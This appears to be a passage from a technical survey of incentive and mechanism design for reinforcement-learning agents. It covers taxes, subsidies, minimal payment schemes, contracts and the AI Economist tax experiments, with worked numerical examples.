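Each agent gives up a share of its own reward and receives a share of what the manager collects. In Escape Room, the manager could take 20% of the reward of the agent that leaves and give it to the agent that pulled the lever. The agent that leaves would end up with 8 and the one that pulled the lever with 1, so the total would still be 9. One weakness is that an agent whose reward is zero is not taxed, however much damage it does, because the tax is a percentage of its own reward.

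Hua and colleagues prove that suitable rates exist, and that a manager which maximises total reward will find rates "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal tax. But the first proof treats the other agents as part of a fixed environment, and the second leaves out their influence on one another. Both simplifications fail when several agents learn at once, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the method than the proofs. In Escape Room and Cleanup, they report much higher social welfare than earlier methods achieved.

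### A flat subsidy for cleaner behaviour

Helou tested a much simpler incentive on a pollution problem. One agent moves along a line towards a goal and has three actions. The fast action pollutes heavily, the slow one pollutes moderately, and a detour carries a penalty for the agent but removes existing pollution. The agent's only objective is to reach the goal quickly. The principal is penalised for pollution at every step and at the end.

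With no payments, the agent mostly chose the fast action and pollution accumulated. Helou then had the principal pay a fixed subsidy for each detour, set to cover what the agent lost by taking it. The agent began to take detours early in each episode, average welfare rose and pollution at the end fell. Helou presents these results in graphs, without giving numbers in the text.

The subsidy follows Pigou in paying for an action that benefits someone else, but its size is based on the agent's cost rather than the harm avoided. It also depends only on the action, so the principal pays for a detour even when there is little pollution to remove. A rule that took account of the pollution level might achieve as much for less money.

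The experiment can't show whether it would, because Helou's measure of welfare ignores how much the principal spends. The experiment also has only one learning agent, so it tests whether an incentive can correct an externality but not whether one can resolve a dilemma among several learners.

### Four objectives

Suppose the manager in the two-agent Escape Room pays $1 + \varepsilon$ for pulling the lever, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. One agent pulls the lever and the other leaves. There are at least three ways to add up the result.

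| What the total includes | Calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents' rewards, with payments | $10 - 1 + (1 + \varepsilon)$ | $10 + \varepsilon$ |
| The agents' rewards and the manager's spending | $10 - 1 + (1 + \varepsilon) - (1 + \varepsilon)$ | $9$ |
| The agents' raw rewards minus payments | $10 - 1 - (1 + \varepsilon)$ | $8 - \varepsilon$ |

A total that counts the payments agents receive but not the manager's spending is a poor objective, because the manager could raise it without limit by giving money away. If the total also subtracts what the manager spends, the payments cancel. Helou defines social welfare this second way.

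Yang and colleagues use the third total for Escape Room, as Akatsuka and colleagues do for the supply chain. It counts a payment as a loss to the manager but not as a gain to the agent. For $n$ agents and $m$ lever-pullers, the best possible score is

$$10(n-m) - m - m(1+\varepsilon).$$

With five agents and two pullers, this is just under 26, compared with 28 before payments. Studies can therefore report different "optimal" scores for identical behaviour.

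The choice also affects what the manager should do. If leaving the room were worth only 1.5, the agents would get a total of 0.5 when one pulls and the other leaves, compared with 0 when both stay put. A manager that lets payments cancel would bring this about. A manager that subtracts a payment of 1.1 would score −0.6 for the same outcome, so it would do better to leave both agents in the room.

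Subtracting payments from the manager's objective makes sense if the manager's budget is scarce or if the manager doesn't care how much money the agents have. But the result is an incomplete measure of how well off everyone is, because it leaves out the money the agents received.

A third possible objective is the principal's own gain. Maximising this can also maximise total welfare. If the principal sees every action and pays the agent exactly what it gives up by taking the desired one, the principal bears the agent's loss as well as its own, so it gains most from the action with the highest total welfare.

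When actions are hidden, maximising the principal's own gain can differ from maximising total welfare. In the earlier example, effort costs the agent 0.8. If a good outcome is worth $v$ to the principal, effort raises total welfare whenever $v$ is above 1. But the principal has to pay 0.9 on average, so effort raises its own gain only when $v$ is above 1.125. Between those values, a self-interested principal won't pay for effort that would benefit the pair. With several agents, Ivanov and colleagues instead have the principal maximise social welfare with as little payment as possible.

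The manager in Yang and colleagues' economy maximises a fourth objective, productivity times equality. Productivity is the total number of coins the agents own. Equality is 1 when they all own the same amount and 0 when one agent owns everything. The manager can therefore raise its score by accepting lower productivity if equality rises enough, or the reverse. An economy with 100 coins and an equality of 0.5 scores 50, while one with 60 coins and an equality of 0.9 scores 54.

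In one training run, the manager quickly raised this score by taxing the most skilled agents so heavily that incomes after redistribution were almost equal. The score peaked by episode 1,300, before the agents had adjusted to the taxes. As they learned that high earnings brought them little, they worked less, and productivity reached its lowest point near episode 8,900. Productivity recovered after the manager changed its rates. The early score was a proxy too, since it measured the economy before the taxes had taken full effect.

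### Cooperation, cost and welfare

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that aiming for as much cooperation as possible, or for a set level of cooperation at the lowest cost, can miss the incentive that maximises welfare. The $N$ players in its model adapt by copying those who earn more, not by reinforcement learning. In one of its two games, a cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give another player a larger benefit $b$, and a defector gives nothing.

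An institution spends $\theta$ on each cooperator, which raises that player's payoff by $a\theta$. The efficiency $a$ is 1 if the money arrives intact and less than 1 if some of it is lost on the way. Nguyen and colleagues define welfare as everyone's payoffs minus the institution's spending. For this game, with $i$ cooperators, their formula simplifies to

$$SW_i = i\,\bigl[\,b - c + (a - 1)\theta\,\bigr].$$

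At $a = 1$ the payments cancel, as in Helou's definition. When $a < 1$, each unit spent on a cooperator reduces welfare by $1 - a$ units.

Take 100 players with $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, values that Nguyen and colleagues use in one simulation. If players respond strongly to differences in payoff, a payment of about 1.28 is enough for 99% long-run cooperation, and each cooperator then adds about 0.74 to welfare. A payment of 3 brings cooperation closer to 100%, but each cooperator then adds only 0.4. A manager rewarded only for cooperation would choose the larger payment.

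A manager that minimises cost instead pays as little as it can. With no target for cooperation, it pays nothing. With a target, it makes the smallest payment that meets the target, and Nguyen and colleagues find that this can be above or below the best payment for welfare. The two objectives conflict most when $a$ exceeds 1. Each unit spent then creates more than a unit of payoff, so larger payments tend to be better for welfare even though they cost more.

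Part of the gap may come from how they add up welfare over time. Their total covers only the periods when the population contains both cooperators and defectors, so it leaves out the time when everyone cooperates. This matters most at $a = 1$, where a larger payment wastes nothing. Their formulas imply that, with 100 players and very strong selection, the total falls by about 40% once the payment passes the level that makes cooperation win. Nobody is worse off, but the population spends less time in the mixed states that the total counts. This affects the exact location of their optimum, but not the argument about money lost on the way.

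In the same framework, reward is better than punishment in most cases. To punish a defector, the institution spends $\theta$ and the defector loses $\hat a\theta$, and both amounts are subtracted from welfare. With 100 players and equal efficiencies, the framework's condition implies that reward does at least as well whenever the efficiency is above about 0.09. This result doesn't apply to a Pigouvian tax, which takes money from the offender but leaves it available for someone else.

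### Who funds the payments

In Escape Room the manager has an outside budget, while Helou's principal pays out of what it gains from the agent's behaviour. The tax in Yang and colleagues' economy is budget-balanced, meaning that it returns to the agents all the money it takes from them. Hua and colleagues only encourage balance, by penalising their manager for any gap between taxes and allowances over an episode.

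A scheme is individually rational if no agent ends up worse off than it would be without the scheme. This matters when agents can leave. Non-negative payments to a single agent always meet the condition, because the agent can keep behaving as before. A tax may violate it by leaving high earners with less than they would otherwise have.

Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, work out when a manager can satisfy both conditions. Each agent chooses a number $x_i$ and keeps adjusting it in whichever direction raises its payoff $f_i(x)$. The manager adds an incentive $y_i(x)$, with linear and quadratic terms, to each agent's payoff, and these incentives must sum to zero whatever the agents do.

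If $W_u$ is the sum of the agents' payoffs, $x_{bs}$ the outcome without the scheme and $\hat x$ the manager's target, the incentives at the target must have the form

$$y_i(\hat x) = \eta_i\,[\,W_u(\hat x) - W_u(x_{bs})\,] + f_i(x_{bs}) - f_i(\hat x),$$

where the shares $\eta_i$ are at least 0 and add up to 1. The last two terms bring each agent back to what it had before, and the first divides up the surplus. This only works if the total at the target is at least as high as it was without the scheme.

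One of their examples has two agents with payoffs

$$f_1 = -(x_1 - 4)^2 - x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2, \qquad f_2 = -(x_2 - 4)^2 - 2x_1x_2.$$

Left alone, the agents settle at $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 0$, with payoffs of 0 and −16. Their total payoff is highest at $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 2$, where the payoffs are 12 and −20. The second agent would lose 4 by moving there, so it needs compensation.

To split the surplus of 8 equally, the first agent pays the second 8, leaving both 4 better off than before. One rule that achieves this has the first agent pay the second $4(x_1 + x_2 - 4)$. The payment is zero at the old equilibrium and 8 at the target, and the rule makes the target the only equilibrium.

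A manager may want to maximise something other than the plain sum, such as a weighted sum that favours some agents. Yan and colleagues also require that no other outcome could make one agent better off without hurting another. With three or more agents, the manager can still reach the best outcome by its own measure among those that don't lower the plain sum. With two, whatever one agent receives the other must pay, so the manager can only reach targets where a small change in one of the two agents' choices would leave the plain sum unchanged.

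Yan and colleagues guarantee that no agent is worse off once behaviour has settled, but an agent may lose money before then. The manager must know a good deal about the agents' payoff functions, though not how fast the agents adjust. Yan and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that these goals cannot be achieved together in some games with private information.

Favouring one agent can also remove the benefit for everyone, which Yan and colleagues call the agent priority paradox. As the weights become more unequal, the manager's target moves further from the outcome with the highest unweighted sum, and the surplus shrinks. If the weights are unequal enough, no surplus is left to share and every agent ends up no better or worse off than it started.

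This happens in their simulated market of four competing firms. The manager's weighted score rises substantially, but only because it counts profits before transfers. After transfers, each firm makes the same profit as before. All four firms raise their prices, the first from 3.26 to 4.23. Yan and colleagues suggest that such a scheme could help control prices without hurting companies. But customers aren't agents in this game, so individual rationality doesn't protect them.

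The manager takes people outside the scheme into account only if its objective includes them. In another of the simulated markets, the manager's objective subtracts 0.2 per unit of output to represent pollution. Every firm then produces less, and no firm's profit falls once transfers are included.

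## How large the payments must be

In a prisoner's dilemma with a strong temptation to defect, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A manager could promise each player just over 2 whenever both cooperate. Each would then get just over 5 from mutual cooperation, which makes it a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by defecting. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. A player that starts cooperating alone drops from 1 to 0, so agents that have already learned to defect would have no reason to stop.

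The manager can remove the bad equilibrium by also promising just over 1 to a lone cooperator. Cooperation is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

| A player's move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, no payments | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, first promise only | 5 + ε | 0 |
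| Cooperate, both promises | 5 + ε | 1 + ε |

Once both players cooperate, the manager pays nothing on the second promise, because neither is cooperating alone. The first promise costs it just over 4 in every round.

Whether this is worth paying depends on the manager's objective. When both players cooperate, their raw rewards add up to 6, so a manager that subtracts payments in full nets slightly under 2. Mutual defection gives it exactly 2 without any payments, so such a manager would rather let both players defect than pay both to cooperate.

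The manager does even better with a third outcome, in which it pays one player just over 1 to cooperate while the other defects. The raw rewards then add up to 5, so the manager nets almost 4. A manager that counts every payment as a loss would therefore pay one player to accept being exploited.

Lowering the temptation from 5 to 4 reverses the ranking. Just over 1 each is now enough for mutual cooperation, which nets the manager almost 4. A lone cooperator nets it almost 3, and mutual defection still gives 2. Write $R$ for the reward from mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $T$ for the temptation. Paying for mutual cooperation beats mutual defection only if

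$$2R - 2(T - R) > 2P, \quad \text{or} \quad T < 2R - P.$$

The limit here is 5, so the first example falls just short. The temptation payoff determines how large the payments must be to get both agents to cooperate, even though neither receives it when they do.

### The cheapest set of promises

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) worked out this price for games in general. They assume only that players avoid dominated strategies, which are moves that never do better than some other move and sometimes do worse. A set of promises is a $k$-implementation if every combination of undominated moves is one the manager wants and costs the manager at most $k$ in total.

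For a single target outcome $z$, the lowest possible $k$ is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i} \bigl[\, U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \,\bigr],$$

where $U_i$ is player $i$'s raw reward, $x_i$ is any move it could make and $z_{-i}$ is what the others do at the target. To calculate it, suppose that everyone else does what the manager wants, and find the most that one player could gain by doing something else. Then add up these gains over all the players. This is the minimal implementation, and in the first prisoner's dilemma it costs 2 + 2 = 4.

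The formula leaves out payments promised for other outcomes, because the manager can make those promises as large as it needs to without having to pay them. An outcome therefore costs nothing to implement exactly when it is already an equilibrium.

Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two agents choosing between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast one to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The manager wants the agents to choose different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast provider is now a dominant strategy for agent 1, and choosing the slow one is dominant for agent 2, so they choose different providers and the manager pays neither.

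The same method would determine who pulls the lever in the one-move, two-agent Escape Room. A flat payment of 1.1 for pulling leaves two equilibria, one for each agent that might pull. To make agent A pull, the manager promises it just over 1 for pulling and just over 11 if both agents pull. It also promises agent B just over 1 for walking to a closed door. Pulling is then dominant for A and leaving is dominant for B, so the manager pays only the amount just over 1 for A's pull.

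### When promises are not free

Besides trust and observable actions, the result requires the manager to know the players' rewards so that it can set the payments. Naive learners pose a further difficulty because they respond only to payments they have received. While exploring, they will reach outcomes that the manager never expected to pay for.

In the service-provider example, two agents that choose at random pick the same provider half the time, so the "free" scheme costs 5 per round on average until they learn. Promising just over 1 to agent 1 and just over 4 to agent 2 would also work, and would cut this cost to about 1.25 per round. A manager of learning agents therefore has a reason to keep even the promises it expects not to pay small, although the formula for $k$ does not include them.

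Private information can make an outcome impossible to implement, however large the payments are. Suppose a player may be in one of two situations that the manager cannot tell apart. In the first, the manager wants the player to choose Up, although Down is worth 7 more to the player. In the second, the manager wants Down, although Up is worth 1 more. The manager can base payments only on the moves it sees, so it must offer the same payments in both situations. No pair of payments works, because the payment for Up would have to be at least 7 higher than the payment for Down in the first situation and at least 1 lower in the second.

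Randomised behaviour is a problem for a similar reason. A manager that sees an agent choose the fast provider cannot tell whether the agent chose it with certainty or by tossing a coin, unless the manager can inspect the agent's program. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard when the manager would accept any outcome from a given set, instead of one particular outcome.

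If the target is already an equilibrium, the manager may need to pay the agents only until they reach it, as may have happened in the supply chain. *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (2023) models players who respond to what the others did in the previous round. The designer looks for the sequence of rewards that moves them from one equilibrium to another at the lowest total cost. In the prisoner's dilemma with only the first promise in place, paying each player just over 1 to cooperate for one round would be enough. Each expects the other to defect again, so the payment makes both switch to cooperating, and the first promise then keeps them cooperating.

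### Contracts over many steps

In a longer game, the payment an agent needs now depends on what it expects to earn later, including any later payments from the manager. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) addresses this in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It treats each state as a small game whose payoffs include expected later rewards, and changes the rewards so that a chosen policy is the only equilibrium of each small game.

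In their 2024 paper on contracts, Ivanov and colleagues have the manager learn what payments to offer. They begin with a single agent and the outcome-based contracts described earlier. The manager offers a new contract in each state, and the agent sees it before acting. The outcome then determines both the payment and the chances of each next state.

They find the contracts by alternating between the two sides:

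1. Start with any payment rule, such as paying nothing.
2. Hold the payment rule fixed and find the agent's best policy, including its response to contracts that the manager is not currently offering.
3. Hold the agent's policy fixed and find the manager's best payment rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the payments stop changing.

Ivanov and colleagues prove that this takes at most $T + 1$ rounds for a game of $T$ steps. No later steps affect the payments at the last step, so those payments are correct after the first round. The payments at the second-to-last step are correct after the second round, and so on back to the first step.

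The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the manager's offers are its best choice from every state onwards, not only from the start. The manager therefore can't use threats that it would not want to carry out, and losing them can cost it money. The earlier example of hidden effort, in which effort costs 0.8 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90%, comes from a two-round game. The manager values a good outcome at about 1.56 and pays the agent 1 for each one. The manager nets 0.5 per round, or 1 in total, and the agent nets 0.1 per round.

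Suppose the manager could bind itself to offer nothing in round two after a bad outcome in round one. The agent would then have a second reason to work in round one, so a payment of 0.9 would be enough, and the manager's expected total would rise to about 1.06. But after a bad outcome, the manager would do better to offer the contract anyway, so the agent has no reason to believe the threat unless something holds the manager to it. In *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) study a principal that can make such commitments and whose policy can depend on the full history.

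Without a fixed last step, the alternating procedure may never settle. In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, a manager calculates that an agent will work in a certain state if it is paid 1.25 for a good outcome there. But this offer makes the state worth staying in, because an idle agent still collects the 1.25 one time in ten. Working usually moves the agent out of the state, so the payment needed to make it work rises to about 1.65. The manager then prefers to offer nothing, which lowers the required payment to 1.25 again, and the cycle repeats.

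The problem disappears if the manager can see the agent's actions. Starting from no payments, one round of the procedure is enough, whether or not the game has a last step. Write $Q(s,a)$ for what the agent would earn without a manager if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did the best it could. To get the action $a^p$, the manager pays

$$b(s, a^p) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^p),$$

which is exactly what the agent gives up. The agent ends up no better off than it would have been if the manager had never existed.

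Ivanov and colleagues also tested a version that learns by trial and error, on randomly generated projects with hidden effort. Each project was a tree of 1,023 states in which the agent chose between high and low effort. Against an agent that responded perfectly, the manager earned within about 2% of the best possible total, although it aimed for the right action in only about 90% of states. Its mistakes were probably in states the agent rarely reached or where the choice made little difference.

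### Several agents and the dominance constraint

For several agents, Ivanov and colleagues drop the assumption that actions are hidden and let payments depend on what every agent does. The alternating procedure still works in theory if the agents always settle on the equilibrium the manager prefers, but independent learners often don't. In the prisoner's dilemma with only the first promise, they could just as well settle on mutual defection.

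The 2024 paper therefore requires the manager's recommended policy to be dominant for every agent. If $\pi_i^*$ is the recommended policy for agent $i$, and $V_i$ is what the agent expects to earn from state $s$ onwards under contract $b_i$, the condition is

$$V_i(s, b_i \mid \pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) \ \ge\ V_i(s, b_i \mid \pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

for every state, every contract, every other policy $\pi_i$ that the agent could use and every combination of policies $\pi_{-i}$ that the other agents could use. The aim is then the same as in $k$-implementation, but with whole policies in place of single moves.

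The manager's own reward puts welfare first:

$$r^M = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i r_i - \sum_i b_i, \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

In the manager's objective, a unit of the agents' raw reward counts ten times as much as a unit of payment. In the first prisoner's dilemma, the manager scores 60 − 4 = 56 for mutual cooperation, 50 − 1 = 49 when only one player cooperates, and 20 for mutual defection, so it no longer does best by paying one player to be exploited. Cost still matters a little, since spending more than 10 to raise welfare by 1 would lower the manager's score.

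The dominance condition covers every policy that the other agents might follow, which is too many to learn about directly. Ivanov and colleagues simplify it to two cases. In each training episode, an agent either follows all of the manager's recommendations or ignores the manager and acts selfishly. The manager learns what each agent could earn in each case and sets payments that cover the difference. An agent receives its payment only if it takes the recommended action.

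### The Coin Game test

The main test uses the Coin Game on a 7 × 7 grid, in episodes of 50 steps. Coins appear at random, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other agent's colour. The agents do best as a group if each leaves the other's coins alone, but a selfish agent takes any coin it can reach.

Ivanov and colleagues first trained the manager, giving it access to estimates of what the agents could earn. They then discarded those agents and trained new ones from scratch. Each new agent learned independently to maximise its own reward plus payments, and the manager had no access to its internals. This is a harder test than using the original agents, since they and the manager had adapted to each other during training.

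In training, the manager reached near-optimal welfare with payments totaling just over 30% of that welfare. The figures were similar for the new agents, which followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90% of the states in an average episode. They seem to have deviated mostly where it did no harm.

The hand-written scheme that did worse on the same budget paid out a constant share of total welfare, so it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. For example, an agent next to the other agent's coin needs a payment to leave it there, but an agent next to its own coin needs no payment.

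They also checked whether an agent could gain by ignoring the manager, by comparing what it earned under its own learned policy with what it would have earned by following every recommendation. The ratio stayed close to 1, both when the other agent followed its recommendations and when it used its own policy. This is good evidence that the payments came close to the minimal implementation, though it covers only the policies these learners found, and a more capable agent might find a better one.

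The 30% figure depends heavily on the rewards in this version of the game. In the standard Coin Game, a coin of either colour is worth 1 to whoever takes it, and an agent loses 2 when the other takes one of its coins. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) calculates that, if one of the agents collects a coin at every step, each agent averages 0.5 per step when both cooperate and 0 when both defect.

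In this simplified game, a defector that collected every coin would get 1 per step, so by the formula for $k$ the manager would have to pay each agent 0.5 to cooperate. Together, these payments would equal all the welfare that cooperation produces. The 2026 paper puts the defector's reward at 1.5, which would double the payments, but this looks too high when there is only one coin per step. With the 0.2 that Ivanov and colleagues use, the defector gets 0.6 and the payment is 0.1 per agent, or 20% of welfare in total, which is much closer to the 30% in their experiment. The standard game would probably require payments several times as large.

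### Nudging

A minimal payment leaves the agent almost indifferent, so a small error can make the payment ineffective. Suppose a manager estimates the temptation payoff in the first prisoner's dilemma at 5 when it is really 5.1, and so offers each player 2 for mutual cooperation. Defecting is still worth 0.1 more to each player, so cooperation collapses. A shortfall of 0.2 in total payments has then reduced welfare by 4.

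Nudging adds a small extra payment as a safety margin. If the manager's estimates of what an agent can earn are off by at most $E$, a margin of $2E$ is enough, because the manager may overestimate earnings from the recommended action by $E$ and underestimate those from the alternative by $E$.

The margin costs more when the manager sees only outcomes. In the hidden-effort example, effort raises the chance of a good outcome by 80 percentage points. To raise the agent's incentive to work by 1, the manager must therefore raise the payment for a good outcome by 1.25, which the agent collects 90% of the time when it works. If effort raised the chance by only 10 points, the payment would have to rise by 10.

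Ivanov and colleagues had to use nudging on a 3 × 3 grid with 20 steps, though not on the 7 × 7 grid. In training, payments of about 30% again appeared to be enough, but the new agents fell short of the best welfare and did no better than under the constant-share scheme. They consistently found policies that earned them 5 to 10% more than following the recommendations did. The researchers suspect that the simplification to two cases caused the problem.

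The researchers then raised the payments in every state by 10% of welfare and gave the constant-share scheme the same increase. The learned scheme now reached the best possible welfare, while the constant-share scheme still fell short. Agents followed the recommendations about 90% of the time, up from about 80%. The researchers found the earlier failure only because they trained new agents. The results from the manager's own training had looked fine.

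### Hidden actions, recruits and fairness

The Coin Game manager sees every action. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) addresses the harder case of several agents whose actions are hidden, where the manager can pay only for the outcome they produce together. According to the paper, no earlier practical algorithm was known for this case. The method does not assume that the agents will settle on the equilibrium the manager prefers, but it also does not impose the stronger requirement of dominance.

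When agents can refuse to take part, payments must also be large enough to get them to join. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Cleanup, the game in which apples grow more slowly as waste builds up. Five agents harvest apples, and the manager can recruit up to five more to clean the river. It pays the recruits by taxing the harvesters' rewards, and each recruit must expect to earn at least zero.

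The manager chooses only the number of cleaners and the tax rate, but testing each combination requires retraining all the agents. Molina Concha and colleagues therefore use a statistical model to choose which combinations to try, and limit each search to 20. The best contract has five cleaners and a tax of only 4%. The harvesters earn 49.96 each, compared with 30.27 without recruits, and the cleaners earn 0.28. The tax can be this low because the cleaners will work for almost nothing. Most of the benefit may come from having five extra agents, so the result gives little indication of how much the harvesters would have to be paid to clean.

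Paying agents as little as they will accept also raises a question of fairness. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies a manager that collects everything the agents produce and pays each agent the same percentage of what that agent produces. Working has a fixed cost, some agents are more productive than others, and any agent may reject the contract.

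Suppose working costs each agent 1, and one agent produces 5 while the other produces 2.5. The first will work for 20% of its output, but the second needs 40%. If the manager offers both 20%, only the first works and the manager keeps 4. If it offers both 40%, both work and the manager keeps 4.5, so it chooses 40%. After the cost of working, the first agent then has 1 left and the second has nothing.

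Tłuczek and colleagues argue that a manager concerned only with its own income may leave agents with almost nothing, which gives them little reason to explore and improve. They add a fairness term to the manager's objective that either rewards the manager for the agents' wealth or penalises differences in wealth. They report that the penalty made outcomes more equal without lowering overall performance. If that result holds more widely, the minimal implementation may pay too little for agents that are still learning, even when it pays enough for agents that already know their best response.

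## Training the manager while the agents learn

Ivanov and colleagues' Coin Game manager set its payments using estimates of what each agent could earn. A manager may start without such estimates, and the agents may keep changing while it looks for the right payments. The simplest approach is simultaneous training, which treats the manager as another reinforcement learner and trains it alongside the agents. The supply-chain manager learned this way. Yang and colleagues call this approach dual-RL in their 2022 paper.

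Each round of training goes as follows:

1. At every step of an episode, the manager observes the state and draws incentives from its policy.
2. The agents act, and each receives its raw reward plus its incentive.
3. When the episode ends, each agent updates its policy to raise its own total reward.
4. The manager uses the same episode to update its policy and raise its own score.

A typical rule for the manager's update is

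$$\Delta\eta \;\propto\; \sum_t \nabla_\eta \log \pi^M_\eta(a^M_t \mid s_t)\; G^M_t,$$

where $a^M_t$ is the set of incentives it chose at step $t$ and $G^M_t$ is the score it collected from then until the end of the episode. The rule makes a choice of incentives more likely if a high score followed it.

The agents don't update their policies until the episode is over. If the manager rewards an agent for pulling the lever in episode 10, the agent becomes slightly more likely to pull it in episode 11, and may need many more updates before it pulls reliably. The manager's score for episode 10 therefore contains no information about whether the reward worked. Yang and colleagues argue that such a manager can learn only if a reward in one episode changes the agents' behaviour and the manager happens to give the same reward again in a later episode, when the benefit appears.

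If the manager's score subtracts payments, the update rule pushes the payment towards zero on average, however much good paying would do later. Luck also has to overcome this push. In the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 4, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Players 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the manager pays $\eta$ for each act of cooperation. On average, the raw rewards add up to $2 + 2p_1 + 2p_2$ and the payments to $\eta(p_1 + p_2)$. The probabilities are fixed within an episode, so raising $\eta$ increases the payments without changing the raw rewards. If each player cooperates a quarter of the time, every extra unit of $\eta$ lowers the manager's average score by 0.5.

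This calculation assumes that agents can't see the incentives before they act. An agent that sees the current rates and has learned what they mean can respond within the same episode.

### The AI Economist

The best-known manager trained alongside its agents is the AI Economist, which sets income taxes. *The AI Economist* (2020) introduced it, and Zheng, Trott and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, also called *The AI Economist*, in 2022. Yang and colleagues later used its simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, for their own tax experiments.

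Either four or ten agents move around a grid where wood and stone reappear at random. An agent with one unit of each can build a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its building skill. Agents can also sell wood and stone to each other for up to 10 coins a unit. Of an agent's 50 possible actions, 44 are offers to buy or sell at a particular price.

Every action costs labour, from 0.05 for a trade to 2.1 for building a house. An agent with $C$ coins that has done $L$ units of labour has utility

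$$u = \frac{C^{\,1-0.23} - 1}{1 - 0.23} - L,$$

so each extra coin is worth a little less than the one before. The agent's reward at each step is the change in $u$. Agents with low building skill learn to gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled buy materials and build. Nobody programmed this division of labour.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year the manager sets the rates for the bracketed tax described earlier, in increments of 5 percentage points. It maximises either equality times productivity or an average of the agents' utilities weighted towards poorer agents. The agents see the tax rates before they start work.

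Untrained agents are a problem in this economy. An agent that moved at every step would build up 210 units of labour cost in an episode. By the utility formula, it would need about 740 coins to make up for that, or 25 houses even at the highest skill level. An agent that explores at random earns nothing like this much, and taxes make matters worse, so it may learn to do nothing at all. Zheng and colleagues therefore train in stages:

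1. For the first 50 million steps there are no taxes, and the cost of labour starts low and rises gradually.
2. Taxes then begin, with a cap on the rates that rises over time. A bonus for randomness makes the manager try widely varying tax schedules.
3. The bonus shrinks, and the manager starts to choose its rates for their effect. The manager and the agents continue to learn together, for a total of 1 billion steps with taxes.

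*The AI Economist*, an earlier preprint by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), lists settings in which the cap starts at 10% and rises over 27 million steps. The tax-free stage lasts 25 million steps in those settings but 50 million in the preprint's text.

Zheng and colleagues present the random taxes as a way to keep training stable, but the taxes probably also reduce the credit problem. Agents that have worked under many tax schedules learn to adjust to whatever rates they see. By the time the manager starts learning in earnest, a change in rates can change behaviour in the same tax year, so the score for that episode reflects the manager's choice. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that the manager failed to improve when they reduced the randomness too quickly, partly because the agents had not yet learned to respond well, which distorted the manager's score. Even with the stages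 in place, that score swung up and down early in training.

### Learned taxes against a formula

Zheng and colleagues first tested the manager on a much simpler economy, where 100 agents each make a single choice of how many hours to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had already derived the best tax for this kind of economy. The marginal rate at income $z$ should be

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

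Here $G(z)$ is the average weight that the welfare measure gives to people earning more than $z$, and $a(z)$ increases with the number of people earning about $z$ relative to the number earning more. The elasticity $e(z)$ is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin. The learned taxes closely matched the formula over five runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two as equal to within statistical noise.

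No formula gives the best tax for Gather-Trade-Build, so Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with Saez's, with a simplified version of US federal income tax and with no tax. Averaged over ten runs, the learned taxes beat Saez's by about 8% on weighted utility and 12% on equality times productivity with four agents, and by 2% and 8.6% with ten agents. On four other maps, with five runs each, the learned taxes again did better, although one of the differences from the US tax was not statistically significant.

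The comparison is a fair test of the formula because Zheng and colleagues gave it the elasticity that worked best. A standard statistical estimate from the agents' incomes was about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare with a value of about 3. With $1 - G = 0.8$ and $a = 2$, for example, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the rate from 31% to 12%.

The mismatch arises partly because Saez's formula ignores trade between the agents. Only the most skilled agent earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket goes up, this agent buys fewer materials, prices fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less even though that rate never applies to them. A manager that learns from the whole economy can account for these effects without anyone having to model them.

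With four agents, the learned rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower on either side. Separate runs in the same setting produced similar schedules, which suggests that this pattern was not an accident of unstable training. The typical distance between two schedules was 0.15 within a setting and 0.57 between settings.

The 2026 survey cautions that the ranking of the taxes depends on the welfare measure and on agents being able to respond only through the actions the simulation allows. Within those actions, the agents found they could reduce their tax by shifting income between years. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy.

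### Looking one update ahead

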